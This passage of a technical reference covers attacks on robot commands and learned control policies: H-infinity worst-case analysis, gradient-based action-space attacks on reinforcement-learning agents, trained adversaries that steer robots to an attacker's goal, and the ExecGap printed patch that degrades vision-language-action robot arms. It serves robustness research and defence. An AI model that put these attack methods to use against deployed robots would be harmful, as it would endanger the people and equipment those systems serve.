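If γ is infinitely large, disturbances are too expensive for the opponent to use, and the equation for X reduces to ordinary optimal control. Its solution is X = 1 + √2, so the controller applies u = −2.41x. To see how this controller handles an attack, write k for the gain, here 2.41, and suppose the attacker applies a steady push w. The deviation settles at w/(k − 1) and the command at −kw/(k − 1). The combined size of the two, relative to w, is

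√(1 + k²) / (k − 1)

This comes to about 1.85. A steady push is the worst case for this plant, because x has less time to respond to a push that keeps changing direction.

Requiring γ = 1.5 raises the gain to about 4.04, which gives a worst-case amplification of about 1.37, below the limit of 1.5. A gain of 3.30 would just meet that limit, but the game also covers machines that don't start at rest. From a starting deviation of 1, the opponent can force a score of 5.17 against the lower gain but only 4.04 against the higher one.

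No gain brings the amplification down to 1 or less. The attack and the command enter through the same channel, so the command has to cancel both the attack and the unstable plant's own growth. It must therefore be larger than the attack, and its size counts towards the amplification. On the stable plant dx/dt = −x + u + w, natural decay offsets part of the attack, and a gain of 1 achieves an amplification of 0.71.

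Control engineers call a disturbance *matched* if it enters through the same channel as the command. An attacker who adds something to a command always creates a matched disturbance. This gives the defender one advantage: the controller can oppose the attack directly. Designers can make x as small as they like by raising the gain, if the actuator is strong enough and the model is accurate.

The higher gain has a price:

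| Property | Gain 2.41 | Gain 4.04 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case amplification | 1.85 | 1.37 |
| Deviation under a steady push of 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Share of each command that must get through for stability | 41% | 25% |
| Longest delay before the plant becomes unstable | 0.52 time units | 0.34 time units |

The stronger controller resists a steady push better and tolerates losing more of each command, but it tolerates less delay, because a strong correction that comes late pushes x past zero. It also turns the same sensor noise into larger commands.

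### When the motors reach their limit

So far, u could be as large as the controller wanted. Suppose instead that the command can't exceed 1 in either direction and that the attacker can add up to 0.3. At a deviation of x, with both sides pushing as hard as they can, the plant follows

dx/dt = x − 1 + 0.3 = x − 0.7

The controller can still bring x back if it is between −0.7 and 0.7. Outside that range, x moves further from zero even with the command at its limit. Without the attacker, the controller could recover from any deviation smaller than 1, so an attacker with less than a third of the motor's strength removes 30 per cent of the recoverable range, and one as strong as the motor removes all of it.

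A better gain doesn't move the boundary, because both controllers in the table already command full power before x reaches 0.7, the stronger one at 0.25 and the weaker at 0.41. Moving the boundary requires a stronger motor or a weaker attacker.

If the system starts from rest, an attacker who can add only 0.3 to the command can't push x past 0.7 against either controller. But a gust could, and so could a short attack that replaces the command. If the attacker holds the command at +1, x passes 0.7 after 0.53 time units, and from then on adding 0.3 is enough to prevent recovery.

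Asif and colleagues found a similarly sharp boundary in a simulated quadcopter. When they altered the motor signals by 500 units, the drone vibrated but completed its mission. When they altered them by 525 units, it crashed. They did not establish whether the motors had reached their physical limit.

Designers usually keep some motor power in reserve. *Robust H∞ Controller Design For INDI-Controlled Quadrotor Using Online Parameter Identification* (2026) requires motor speeds to stay between 10 and 100 per cent of the maximum while the drone rolls or pitches by up to 45 degrees. This requirement covers normal manoeuvres, but an attacker can use up the reserve.

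### Estimating and cancelling a disturbance

A *disturbance observer* estimates w and subtracts it from the command. In the scalar plant, it could measure how fast x is changing and subtract the part due to x and u, which leaves w. Against a steady push of 0.3, a gain of 4.04 leaves a deviation of 0.10, but a controller that also subtracts an accurate estimate of w brings x back to zero with a command of only −0.3.

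This works so well because the disturbance is matched. A sideways gust on a quadrotor is unmatched, because the rotors can't push sideways until the drone has tilted. The observer also can't distinguish an attack from wind or an error in its model, which is why Muniraj and Farhood's estimator needed separate unknowns for the wind and raised more false alarms when its aerodynamic model was wrong. The distinction matters less for cancelling the disturbance than for raising an alarm.

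*Improving Incremental Nonlinear Dynamic Inversion Robustness Using Robust Control in Aerial Robotics* (2025) combines incremental nonlinear dynamic inversion with H-infinity control on a drone. The inner loop uses measured angular acceleration to correct for disturbances, and the outer H-infinity controller sets the drone's tilt. In the analysis, disturbance estimation made the system more robust, and the commands stayed within the actuators' limits.

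Measuring motor speeds makes it easier to estimate the attack. *Path Invariance of a Quadrotor System under Cyber Attacks with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) simulates a 1.1 kg quadrotor with one rotor under attack and three others that can each produce 0 to 8 newtons of thrust. The controller doesn't know the rule behind the attack, but a speed sensor on every motor gives it the attack's current value. The sensors only help if the attacker can't falsify their readings too.

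An attack that never stops has unlimited total energy, so a limit on energy eventually becomes too loose to be useful. *Input-to-state stability* limits the deviation itself. With a gain of 4.04, the scalar plant satisfies

|x(t)| ≤ |x(0)|e^(−3.04t) + |w|max / 3.04

The effect of the starting deviation dies away, and the remaining deviation is proportional to the largest push. If the attacker can add at most 0.3, x ends up within about 0.1 of zero, however long the attack lasts and however the attacker varies it. This bound, too, assumes that the motor never reaches its limit.

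### Which attacks the guarantee covers

The derivation of the H-infinity guarantee does not depend on the source of the disturbance w. The same limit therefore applies whether w comes from a gust, a faulty circuit or an attacker with full knowledge of the controller, provided that the source can only add a disturbance of limited size. Engineers developed this theory for wind and wear, but it applies to this kind of attack without modification.

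Muniraj and Farhood relied on this for the small errors that their irregular pulses let through. They measured the ratio that γ limits, which is the aircraft's position error relative to the size of all the disturbances. They calculated that the leftover errors could raise the worst-case ratio by at most 17 per cent. The largest ratio rose by 5 per cent in 1,800 simulated laps of a racetrack-shaped course, and by 9 per cent in 21 laps flown with artificial errors of this kind. Both results are below the calculated limit, although 21 laps is a small sample for a worst case.

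The hardware weakened the attack, so the controller had to handle only what remained. Without that hardware, the assumed attacker could shorten any pulse to its minimum, driving a control surface all the way to one side. In that direction, the attacker would be as strong as the servo, and the scalar plant shows that no choice of gain could compensate.

The guarantee is of little use against *full replacement* of commands. If an attacker replaces every command to the scalar plant with zero, this appears in the equations as a disturbance of w = 4.04x, which cancels the controller's command. With γ = 1.5, the guarantee then allows an output energy of up to 36.8x² at each moment, and the actual figure is 17.4x². The inequality holds even as x grows without limit, because the disturbance grows with x. The guarantee would be informative only if w had a fixed limit, and an attacker who controls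 the wire doesn't have to respect one.

Model error is the other main gap in the guarantee. If only half of each command takes effect, a gain of 4.04 still stabilises the plant, but the worst-case amplification rises from 1.37 to about 4.1, far above the guaranteed limit of 1.5. An attacker can cause this error by scaling the commands.

Engineers can allow for such errors if they can bound them in advance. Muniraj and Farhood's figure of 17 per cent comes from a method that describes each imperfection with an inequality and calculates the worst result the inequalities together permit. Their analysis included aerodynamic errors, delays and the limits of the actuators. The quadrotor design with the motor-speed limits requires a *gain margin* of 4 decibels at the actuator input, so the drone must stay stable even if something multiplies the effect of its commands by about 1.6. With the expected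 model errors included, the requirement falls to 2 decibels, or a factor of about 1.3. No such margin covers an attack that reverses a command's sign.

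## Computed attacks on learned policies in simulation

In the H-infinity game, a formula gave the worst disturbance, which pushed x further in the direction it had already strayed. A neural network that lands a spacecraft or walks a robot comes with no such formula, so researchers search for the worst disturbance by computer. *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks On Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lee, Ghadai and colleagues, 2019) describes this problem for reinforcement learning as finding the changes that reduce a policy's reward the most when an attacker can change its commands only by a limited amount.

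A survey, *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), credits this work with first extending attacks on such policies from observations to actions. That slightly overstates its novelty, because Tessler, Efroni and Mannor had already trained policies against an adversary that changed their actions in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (2019). However, they did this to make the policies more robust, while Lee, Ghadai and colleagues studied how best to attack a policy that was already trained.

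The attacker can alter the commands directly, run the simulator in which the policy was trained, and read the policy's network, so the attack is white-box. The policy has no detector or other active defence.

### The worst change to one command

The *myopic* attack treats each time step separately. It looks for the change d that minimises the reward from now until the end of the episode, on the assumption that nobody interferes with the later commands:

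R(s₀, u₀ + d) + R(s₁, u₁) + … + R(s_T, u_T), with ‖d‖ ≤ b

Here R is the reward, s₀ is the current state, u₀ is the current command and b is the budget for one step. At the next step, the attacker solves the problem again with a fresh budget.

The attacker finds d by *gradient descent*. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the command raises the predicted reward fastest. The attacker moves the command slightly in the opposite direction and can then recalculate the gradient and repeat.

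If the resulting change exceeds the budget, *projection* replaces it with the nearest change that fits. Suppose gradient descent gives changes of 0.9 to one engine's command and 1.2 to another's, and b = 1. If the budget limits the square root of the summed squares, the change measures 1.5, so both parts shrink by a third, to 0.6 and 0.8. If the budget limits the plain sum, both parts lose 0.55 and become 0.35 and 0.65. Projection under the plain sum shrinks the smaller part by a larger proportion and can reduce it to zero, so it concentrates the attack on fewer actuators.

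The attacker doesn't have the reward function, so it relies on the policy's network instead. Some policies contain an estimate of the total reward that each command will bring, and the attacker can minimise that estimate. Others output a probability for each possible command. In that case, the attacker assumes that likely commands are good and shifts the command towards unlikely ones.

Using probabilities in this way is crude. If they form a bell curve, as they did in the group's later experiments, each step toward lower probability moves the command further from the policy's most probable one, on whichever side of it the policy's random sample fell. A change in the opposite direction might have done more harm.

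### When to spend the budget

The timing of a change can matter as much as its size. Take either plant from the first worked example, which with its policy follows

x_next = 0.5x + d

and let x start at zero. The attacker has a total budget of 0.3. Spending it all at once takes x to 0.3, after which x halves at every step. Spending 0.1 at each of three steps takes x through 0.1 and 0.15 to a peak of only 0.175, because the policy has already removed part of each push when the next one comes. If x = 0.25 counts as a crash, only the single push causes one.

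The ranking can also reverse. If the actuator can't pass on more than 0.1 at a time, the single push moves x only to 0.1, while the spread-out attack still reaches 0.175. If harm means total deviation over time, the two schedules tie at 0.6 each in the original example. An attacker therefore needs to know something about the plant to choose between them.

The *look-ahead* attack has a total budget B for a window of H steps. At each step, the attacker runs a copy of the policy and its environment through the rest of the window and uses the gradient to calculate a desired change for every step. The attacker then divides the budget by projection, giving more to steps with larger desired changes. The attacker makes only the first change, subtracts its size from the budget, and plans the rest again. The budget resets to B at the start of each window.

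The published procedure advances the copy with the policy's unaltered commands, so the forecast leaves out the effects of the planned changes. Replanning at every step corrects for each change only after it has been made.

### Landers and walkers under attack

Lee, Ghadai and colleagues tested both attacks in five simulated tasks. In Lunar Lander, a policy lands a small craft with one command for the main engine and one for the side engines. Bipedal Walker has four joints to control, and the other three tasks use the walkers Hopper, Half-Cheetah and Walker. The budget B was 3 to 5 for the lander, 7 to 9 for Bipedal Walker and 2 to 4 for the others, in windows of 5 or 10 steps. The myopic attack and a random baseline attack each had a budget of B/H per step.

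With a budget of 3 over 5 steps, only the look-ahead attack lowered the lander's reward. With a budget of 5, the myopic attack had a visible effect and the look-ahead attack had a severe one. The look-ahead attack was generally stronger in the other tasks too, but its advantage shrank as the budget grew.

The team plotted these losses for ten episodes per setting but did not tabulate them. *Robustifying Reinforcement Learning Agents via Action Space Adversarial Training* (Tan, Esfandiari and colleagues, 2020), from the same group, gives figures for the myopic attack. With a budget of 1 per step, the attack reduced the lander's average reward from 2.21 to 0.74. On the paper's scale, a score below 1 means that the lander crashed or flew out of the frame.

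A budget of 1 allows large changes to the lander's commands, which range from −1 to 1. A main-engine command of 0 or less turns the engine off, and a command above 0 sets it between half and full power. A change of 1 can therefore take the engine from full power to off.

This may also explain part of the look-ahead attack's advantage. With a budget of 3 over 5 steps, the myopic attack can lower a full-power command by 0.6, which leaves the engine running at 70 per cent. The look-ahead attack can save some of its budget for larger changes. In the version that limits the square root of the summed squares over time, if all the planned changes are equally large, the first change in a window can be about 1.3, enough to switch the engine off. Testing a myopic attack with the same uneven schedule would have shown how much the forecast itself contributed.

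However, concentrating the changes on too few steps weakened the attack. When the projection favoured a few strong changes, the lander's vertical engine tended to switch off, but the policy could often restart it in time. Weaker changes at nearly every step left the policy no time to recover. As in the example with a limited actuator, once a change has switched the engine off, making that change larger has no further effect.

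The attacks also show which actuators matter most. In most of the lander's episodes, the look-ahead attack altered the main engine's commands more than the side engines'. In one episode the craft landed, lifted off again and hovered until time ran out, burning fuel.

That example shows why lost reward can be a poor measure of harm. By Tan's figures, firing the main engine reduces the reward by 0.3 per step and a crash reduces it by 100, so hovering for 333 steps loses about as much as the crash penalty. One type of policy tended to fail by hovering, while another crashed at once, which ended the episode before it could lose more. The owner of a real spacecraft would presumably not rank these failures by lost reward.

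### Steering a robot to the attacker's goal

An attacker may want to steer a robot to a particular place. The policy's network is of little help, because it contains information about which commands serve the policy's goal but not about which serve the attacker's. In *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020), Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues therefore trained a second policy to steer the robot.

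This adversary adds a perturbation to each command. It is rewarded as the robot gets closer to the attacker's goal and penalized when the robot reaches its own goal. Training the adversary requires a working copy of the policy and its environment but no access to the network's internals, so the attack is black-box.

The team tested it in simulation on a simple robot that drives and turns and on a car with two driven wheels. An episode lasted 1,000 steps, and a new pair of goals appeared whenever the robot reached either one. The table gives the average number of goals reached per episode when the two goals were at least 0.5 units apart. Every adversary also received the distance to its own goal.

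| Robot | What the adversary observed | Attacker's goals | Robot's own goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Sensor readings and commands | 6.22 | 2.66 |
| Simple | Commands only | 11.12 | 0.78 |
| Car | Sensor readings and commands | 1.46 | 3.62 |
| Car | Commands only | 5.46 | 4.74 |

Surprisingly, the adversaries with less information did better. Sensor readings can't make the best possible attack worse, because a perfect adversary could ignore them, but they made training harder. On the simple robot, four of the five adversaries that observed only commands learned the task well, compared with two of the five that also had sensor readings. As with the jammer that improved when its observations were noisy, the weaker results probably understate what an attacker could achieve.

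Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues expect action attacks to be harder than observation attacks in one respect. False sensor data can lead a policy to issue the very commands that make it fail. When an attacker alters only the commands, the policy still receives the robot's true position, and its next command tends to correct the error.

Some policies resisted much better than others. The team trained 15 more policies on the car and found that those that often commanded the maximum or minimum were harder for an adversary to steer. The reason may be the limits on the commands. Suppose that an adversary can add at most 1 in either direction to commands between −1 and 1. It can turn a command of 0.2 into −0.8, which reverses the motion, but it can only cancel a command of 1. The team doesn't recommend on–off control as a general remedy because it wears out machinery. Favoring such control also conflicts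 with advice for observation attacks, where earlier work had found smoother policies more robust.

Fine-tuning an already trained policy against the adversary recovered about half of the performance lost to the attack. For vulnerable policies with the nearest goals, it reduced the number of the attacker's goals reached per episode from 10.82 to 6.04 and raised the number of the robot's own goals reached from 0.96 to 5.72. Without an attack, the robot reached 11.5 of its own goals before fine-tuning and 9.44 afterwards. These figures are averages over five policies, of which three became robust and were difficult for new adversaries to attack, while two stayed vulnerable. Training from scratch against an adversary failed altogether.

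### Two kinds of attack, one change of policy

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) show in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* that attacks on observations and attacks on actions both have the same effect on what the robot does as replacing the policy with another one.

In state s, a policy issues the command π(s). If an attacker changes the observation from s to h(s), the robot carries out π(h(s)). If the attacker instead adds d(s) to the command, the robot carries out π(s) + d(s). Either way, the robot behaves as if it had a different policy in the true state s. If the policy is u = −0.7x, for example, adding 0.1 to the measured x has the same effect as subtracting 0.07 from the command.

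Strong attacks on a policy's observations are easier to find by searching over its commands first, because a camera image contains thousands of numbers while a robot may have only a few commands. Sun and colleagues first search for the most harmful change in behaviour and then look for an observation that produces it. They prove that one of the strongest observation attacks always pushes the policy as far as the budget allows in some direction, so the main problem is finding that direction.

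Unlike an attack on the commands themselves, an observation attack, by the team's definition, can only produce commands that the policy would issue for some nearby observation. If the policy never commands more than 0.05 in either direction, no false reading can make it command 0.1, but an attacker on the actuator's wire can send 0.1 directly. Stuxnet's 1,410 Hz was presumably a command of this kind, because false sensor readings alone would probably not have made the control program issue it.

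This matters for the team's claim that a policy robust to policy changes is robust to both kinds of attack. The claim holds only if the changes considered include commands outside the policy's usual range. A set of changes built from false observations doesn't include those commands.

Attacks that are equivalent in this sense can also differ in how dangerous they are. *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (Glossop, Panerati and colleagues, 2022) found learned controllers more robust to disturbed actions than to disturbed observations or dynamics. This fits the idea that a policy with accurate observations can correct its course. However, the study didn't search for the worst disturbances, and a search can make a large difference.

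### Walking robots with altered joints

Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations*, measured that difference on three simulated walking robots. They focused mainly on *offline* reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from a fixed set of recordings and never tries out its own commands. *Online* learning works by trial and error.

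The team multiplied the command to each joint by its own factor, which stayed the same for a whole episode. Each factor lay between 0.7 and 1.3 on Hopper and HalfCheetah, and between 0.5 and 1.5 on Ant. The team either chose the factors at random or found them with an evolutionary search, which combined and varied candidate sets for 30 generations and kept those that lowered the reward most. The search needed no access to the policy's network, but it required a great many simulated walks.

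Each figure below is the average reward for three learning methods:

| Robot | Learning | Normal joints | Random factors | Searched factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Offline | 2,533 | 1,624 | 376 |
| Hopper | Online | 3,039 | 2,036 | 426 |
| HalfCheetah | Offline | 10,814 | 7,756 | 595 |
| HalfCheetah | Online | 7,187 | 5,997 | 4,180 |
| Ant | Offline | 4,467 | 3,090 | −1,280 |
| Ant | Online | 5,641 | 4,183 | 1,427 |

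Random factors reduced the policies' reward by between 17 and 36 per cent, and factors of the same maximum size found by search reduced it far more for most policies. In the first worked example, halving every command only slowed the plant's recovery. A walking robot's joints must work together, so making some commands too strong and others too weak can presumably ruin its gait even though every command still has the right sign.

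Ayabe and colleagues conclude that offline learning is more vulnerable than online learning, but their figures make this less clear. On Hopper, offline and online policies both lost about 85 per cent of their reward. The offline policies in the table had learned from recordings of expert walkers. When the team used recordings of less-trained walkers instead, offline policies on HalfCheetah kept 59 per cent of their reward under the searched factors, about the same share as online policies. On Ant they kept 43 per cent, against 25 per cent for online policies.

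The team's explanation is that mediocre walkers visit a wider range of states, so their recordings give a policy more examples of the situations that altered joints cause. At least on HalfCheetah, the reason may instead be that a slower gait is easier to keep stable. The expert recordings produced policies with almost twice the normal reward, which depends mostly on walking speed.

Altering the recorded commands did not clearly help. The team had no new outcomes for the altered commands, so the data paired each one with the result of the original command. Policies trained on recordings with changes found by search walked badly even with normal joints.

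### A picture that makes a robot arm move badly

*ExecGap* (Tang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) attacks *vision-language-action models*, which take a camera image and a written instruction and output movements for a robot arm. The attack uses a computed patch, a small picture that makes such a model issue commands the arm has trouble carrying out. This widens the gap between a command and the resulting motion without tampering with the command itself.

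A robot arm can't move its hand equally well in every direction. In some directions the joints have to turn a long way to move the hand a little, and in others the motors lack the torque to accelerate it quickly. The team calculated these weak directions from the arm's geometry, mass and motor limits, then adjusted the patch so that the model's commands pointed in those directions.

ExecGap is an input attack, which this reference calls an observation attack. The attacker changes only what the camera records. The model then issues a harmful command, which reaches the controller unaltered, but the arm's physical limits keep it from moving as commanded. A monitor that compared commands with motion might still report tampering because of this mismatch. On one set of simulated tasks, ExecGap raised the average angle between the commanded and actual movement from 15 to 34 degrees. Earlier patches,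 which did not exploit the arm's physical limits, raised it only to between 19 and 22 degrees.

The weak directions are only part of the explanation. The team also gave the arm commands of equal size in different directions, from 400 simulated states. On the same kind of task, commands in weak directions missed by 25 degrees on average and random ones by 15. Commands that reversed an expert's movement missed by 23 degrees, so a badly chosen direction can cause nearly as much mismatch without any calculation of the arm's limits.

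The larger mismatch did not make tasks fail more often either. In simulation, ExecGap reduced the success rate of the model OpenVLA to zero, but so did most of the earlier patches. On two other models, it left success rates between about 47 and 72 per cent, and an earlier patch often lowered them further.

The team then printed the patch and laid it on a table in front of real arms, with 50 normal and 50 attacked trials for each combination:

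| Arm | Model | Success without patch | Success with patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinova Jaco2 | OpenVLA | 64% | 28% |
| ROKAE xMate ER7 Pro | OpenVLA | 74% | 36% |
| ROKAE xMate ER7 Pro | π₀ | 86% | 48% |

These trials show that a printed picture can disrupt a real robot. They leave open whether the arm's weak directions caused the failures, because the team reported only success rates and tried no other patches on the real arms. In simulation, a random patch lowered success by 2 to 8 percentage points, so simply having a picture on the table probably explains only a small part of the drop.

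The names of such attacks can be misleading. *BadWAM* (2026) describes an "action-only" attack on models that predict both a robot's next actions and what its camera will record. This attack also alters the camera image. It is called "action-only" because the attacker tries to change the model's actions, regardless of what happens to its predicted images. The attack cut one model's success rate from 96.5 to 43.1 per cent.

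### Who can write to the action stream?

An ExecGap attacker needs only a place in the camera's view, but the computed action attacks require the ability to change the commands at every step. Earlier cases show that this can happen. Malware rewrote RAVEN II's torques after the safety check, and radio waves set the angle of the Cessna's ailerons.

An attacker with that much access may not need a computed attack, though, because someone who can write any value to a drone's motors can stop them. Lee, Ghadai and colleagues say an attacker might have a budget because of a physical limit, such as the energy needed to influence an actuator, or because the attacker wants to remain unnoticed. The small servo errors that got through Muniraj and Farhood's irregular pulses are a realistic example of a physical limit.

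The evidence that the attacks are stealthy is weaker, because the tests included no detector and the team left a measure of detectability to future work. The size of a change doesn't reliably indicate how easy it is to detect. A zero-dynamics attack can grow large without showing up in the sensor readings, and a watermark can expose a control surface even when it is frozen near its normal position.

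Assuming a fixed budget per step is also a simplification. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025), which trains policies to withstand such attacks, makes this assumption but acknowledges that the budget may vary in real applications. For instance, the strength of a radio attack on an aircraft would change with the aircraft's distance from the attacker.

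The look-ahead attack requires the most knowledge. It uses a simulated copy of the environment that starts from the same random seed and replays every past command to reach the same state. No attacker would have such an exact copy of a real drone and the wind around it. Later work relaxes some of these requirements. *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Control* uses a learned model of the dynamics to plan attacks, and the survey describes a black-box method by Luo and colleagues that searches a tree of possible changes.

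Designers already have the policy's network and a simulator, so they can run the white-box attacks as tests to find out which actuator an attacker would choose and how small a change would cause a failure.

Speed is another obstacle for a real attacker. For the small network on Hegre and colleagues' quadcopter, simulating ten steps ahead would take nearly 1.4 of the roughly 1.5 milliseconds in each cycle, not counting the time to compute gradients or simulate physics. A trained adversary of similar size would need only one pass per command, so it would be more practical for malware on a flight computer.

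## Training policies against an adversary that changes their actions

Designers can prepare a policy for attacks on its commands through *action-robust training*. An adversary changes the commands while the policy is learning, and the policy learns to do as well as it can despite the changes. Tessler and colleagues introduced the method in 2019, but they were less concerned with hackers than with differences between simulators and real robots. The adversary stood in for sudden pushes and wrong estimates of a robot's mass.

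### Two ways to share control

At each step, the policy issues a command u and the adversary chooses a command v from the same range. A number α between 0 and 1 sets the adversary's strength.

In the *replacement* model, the actuators carry out the adversary's command v with probability α and the policy's command u otherwise. With α = 0.1, the adversary controls one step in ten on average and can send any valid command in that step.

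In the *mixing* model, the actuators always carry out a blend of the two:

ũ = (1 − α)u + αv

With mixing, the adversary influences every step, but only slightly. It changes the command by α(v − u), which is at most 2α if commands run from −1 to 1. Tessler and colleagues compare mixing to a constant force on the robot, such as extra weight, and replacement to a sudden shove.

Training looks for the policy π that solves

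max_π min_ν E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where ν is the adversary's rule for choosing v. The inner minimum finds the adversary that does the most harm to a given policy. The outer maximum picks the policy whose worst case is least bad. H-infinity control rests on a similar game, but there the disturbance pays for its energy, while here α limits it.

Neither model represents a sustained takeover well. The replacement model decides independently at each step whether to replace the command, so long runs of replaced commands almost never occur. During Dayanıklı's Block flight, interference drowned out about 120 servo pulses in a row. If the adversary replaces each command with probability α = 0.1, the chance that it replaces 120 given commands in a row is 1 in 10¹²⁰.

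### When a coin flip beats a fixed command

A single-step task shows how the two models differ. Commands range from −1 to 1, the reward is the square of the executed command, and α = 0.1.

Under replacement, the expected reward is 0.9u² + 0.1v². The adversary picks v = 0 and the policy picks u = 1 or −1, which earns the policy 0.9. Each player's command has its own term, so neither player's best choice depends on the other's.

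Under mixing, the reward is (0.9u + 0.1v)². If the policy always issues 1, the adversary chooses −1 and the policy earns 0.8², or 0.64. If the policy instead flips a fair coin between 1 and −1, any nonzero v lowers the reward for one outcome and raises it for the other. The average reward is 0.81 + 0.01v², so the adversary's best choice is v = 0, and the policy earns 0.81.

The best policy may have to be random if the adversary mixes its own action with the policy's. Tessler and colleagues prove that if the adversary replaces the policy's action instead, some deterministic policy is always at least as good as any random one.

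The coin flip helps only because the adversary must choose v before seeing the result. In the model, the adversary knows the state but not the command the policy has just issued. A real attacker between the policy and the motors may be able to read that command first, as malware on RAVEN II's computer could have done with the torques it altered. Such an attacker can always oppose the command the coin selected, which lowers the reward back to 0.64.

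### From exact calculation to neural networks

For a task with a finite number of states and known rewards and transition probabilities, Tessler and colleagues solve the replacement game by *policy iteration*, which repeats two steps. The first holds the adversary fixed and calculates the policy's best response. The second holds the policy fixed and changes the adversary's choice in each state to the command with the lowest sum of immediate reward and discounted future reward.

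A gentler version moves the adversary only a fraction η of the way towards its new rule. The team proves that the expected reward converges to the game's equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing its rule alone. Each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most

1 − η + γη

With γ = 0.99 and η = 1, this factor is 0.99, so 69 rounds are enough to halve the error. With η = 0.1, it takes about ten times as many rounds, but the team expects this slower version to tolerate calculation errors better.

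The second step, the adversary's update, is easy under replacement because the two commands don't interact within a time step. Under mixing, the adversary's most harmful command v depends on the policy's command u, so the update requires solving a small game in every state.

Robots have continuous states and commands, so the team replaced the exact calculation with neural networks for the policy, the adversary and a *critic*, which estimates the total reward the other two will produce together. Training uses the critic's gradient to adjust the policy to raise this estimate and the adversary to lower it, usually with several policy updates for each adversary update.

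The convergence proof assumes exact calculation, so it doesn't cover this version, whose networks only approximate. The mixing version departs further from the theory. It uses an update scheme proved to converge only for replacement, and its policy network outputs a single command for each state, so it can't choose between commands at random.

In theory, the order of the maximum and the minimum shouldn't matter under replacement, so the team tried giving the adversary the extra updates instead of the policy. The resulting policies were worse, which contradicted the theory. The team suggests that the policy may have had too few updates, or that a faster-learning adversary may have pushed both players into a poor solution.

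### Heavier robots and random commands

Tessler and colleagues tested both models on robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. They tuned the settings on Hopper, a one-legged robot, trying α values from 0.01 to 0.2 and 2 to 20 policy updates per adversary update. Replacement worked best with α between 0.1 and 0.15. Mixing showed no clear pattern, and slight changes to its settings could alter the results radically. They chose α = 0.1 for both models and used the same settings on the other robots.

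In most tasks, policies trained with either model did better than ordinarily trained ones when the team changed a robot's mass or replaced some of its commands with random ones. They also did better when nothing was disturbed. The team suggests that the adversary acts as *regularisation*, which keeps a network from fitting its training conditions too closely.

To find out where the gains came from, the team also trained policies on data gathered without the adversary, but still calculated the updates as if it were present. Mixing kept most of its advantage over the ordinary method, while replacement no longer had one. Part of replacement's benefit therefore seems to come from the unfamiliar situations that the adversary creates. Replacement beat the ordinary method even without the random exploration that such training normally needs.

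On the inverted pendulum task, in which a cart has to balance a pole, the policy trained under replacement did worse than an ordinary one. The team gives two possible reasons. The settings came from Hopper and may not have suited the pendulum, or the adversary may have been too strong for the policy to learn the task.

The second reason is plausible for an unstable machine. Zhai, Luo and colleagues point out that when a system is hard to stabilise, a powerful adversary is easier to learn than a stable policy. The earlier plant dx/dt = x + u shows why. If commands can't exceed 1 in either direction, a policy without an adversary can recover from any deviation below 1. Under mixing, the policy can push back with at most 1 − α while the adversary pushes outwards with α, so at full effort

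dx/dt = x − (1 − 2α)

With α = 0.1, the policy can recover only from deviations below 0.8, and with α = 0.3, only from those below 0.4. An untrained policy soon exceeds the limit, and then no action lets it recover.

These tests did not include a deliberate attacker. They used a heavier body, which doesn't change in response to the policy, and random commands, which aren't chosen to cause the worst outcome. In Ayabe and colleagues' tests on walking robots, most policies performed far worse under changes found by search than under random ones, so the 2019 results provide little evidence about security.

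### An adversary that pushes the body

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) trained policies against an adversary that applies outside forces to the robot's body, such as pushes to the foot in the Hopper task. The method treats every simulator error as an extra force and lets the adversary learn which forces do the most damage. On five simulated tasks, the resulting policies outperformed ordinary ones even when tested without the adversary, and their performance depended less on the random starting point of training.

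A policy trained only against altered commands isn't exposed to unmatched disturbances from outside forces, such as a sideways gust on a quadrotor. But for an attack on the commands, this narrower training is closer to the real threat. It is also easier to set up, because the designer doesn't have to build outside forces into the simulator or decide which parts of the body the adversary may push.

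*Taming the Adversary* (2026) describes another difficulty with adversaries that apply outside forces. They can learn faster than the policy, become too aggressive and make training unstable. Restricting the adversary to changing the policy's commands limits its influence. According to the paper, this works better for errors in commands than for lasting changes in a robot's dynamics, though Tessler's results with changed masses give some reason to doubt that. Other researchers have returned to control theory to limit the adversary, including Lee and Lee (2025), who train neural networks to play the H-infinity game.

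### How much experience robustness requires

Policy iteration needs the rewards and transition probabilities in advance. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, studied how much trial and error a learner needs without them. They used the replacement model in tasks with S states, A possible commands and episodes of H steps, where each step earns between 0 and 1. Their method works backwards from the last step with

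V(s) = (1 − α) max_u Q(s, u) + α min_v Q(s, v)

Q(s, u) is the expected reward after the machine executes u in state s, if the contest continues from the next step. V(s) is the average of Q(s, u) for the best and worst commands, weighted by how often each player is in control.

Q is unknown, so the learner keeps an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of it. The policy picks the command with the highest optimistic estimate, and a simulated adversary picks the one with the lowest pessimistic estimate. With high probability, the policy's true worst-case reward lies between the two estimates for the starting state. The difference between these two estimates is a *certificate*, a limit on how far the policy can be from the best one.

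To get within a small margin m of the best worst-case reward, the learner needs a number of episodes proportional to

SAH³ / m²

apart from logarithmic factors. Ordinary reinforcement learning has a proven minimum of the same form, so in this setting robustness costs almost no extra experience. A general method for two-player games can need A times as many episodes.

The method is still impractical for a drone, because the number of episodes grows with the number of states. Dividing each of the 15 inputs to Hegre and colleagues' flight network into just ten levels would give 10¹⁵ states. The certificate also holds only for the α the designer chose.

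### Choosing the adversary's strength

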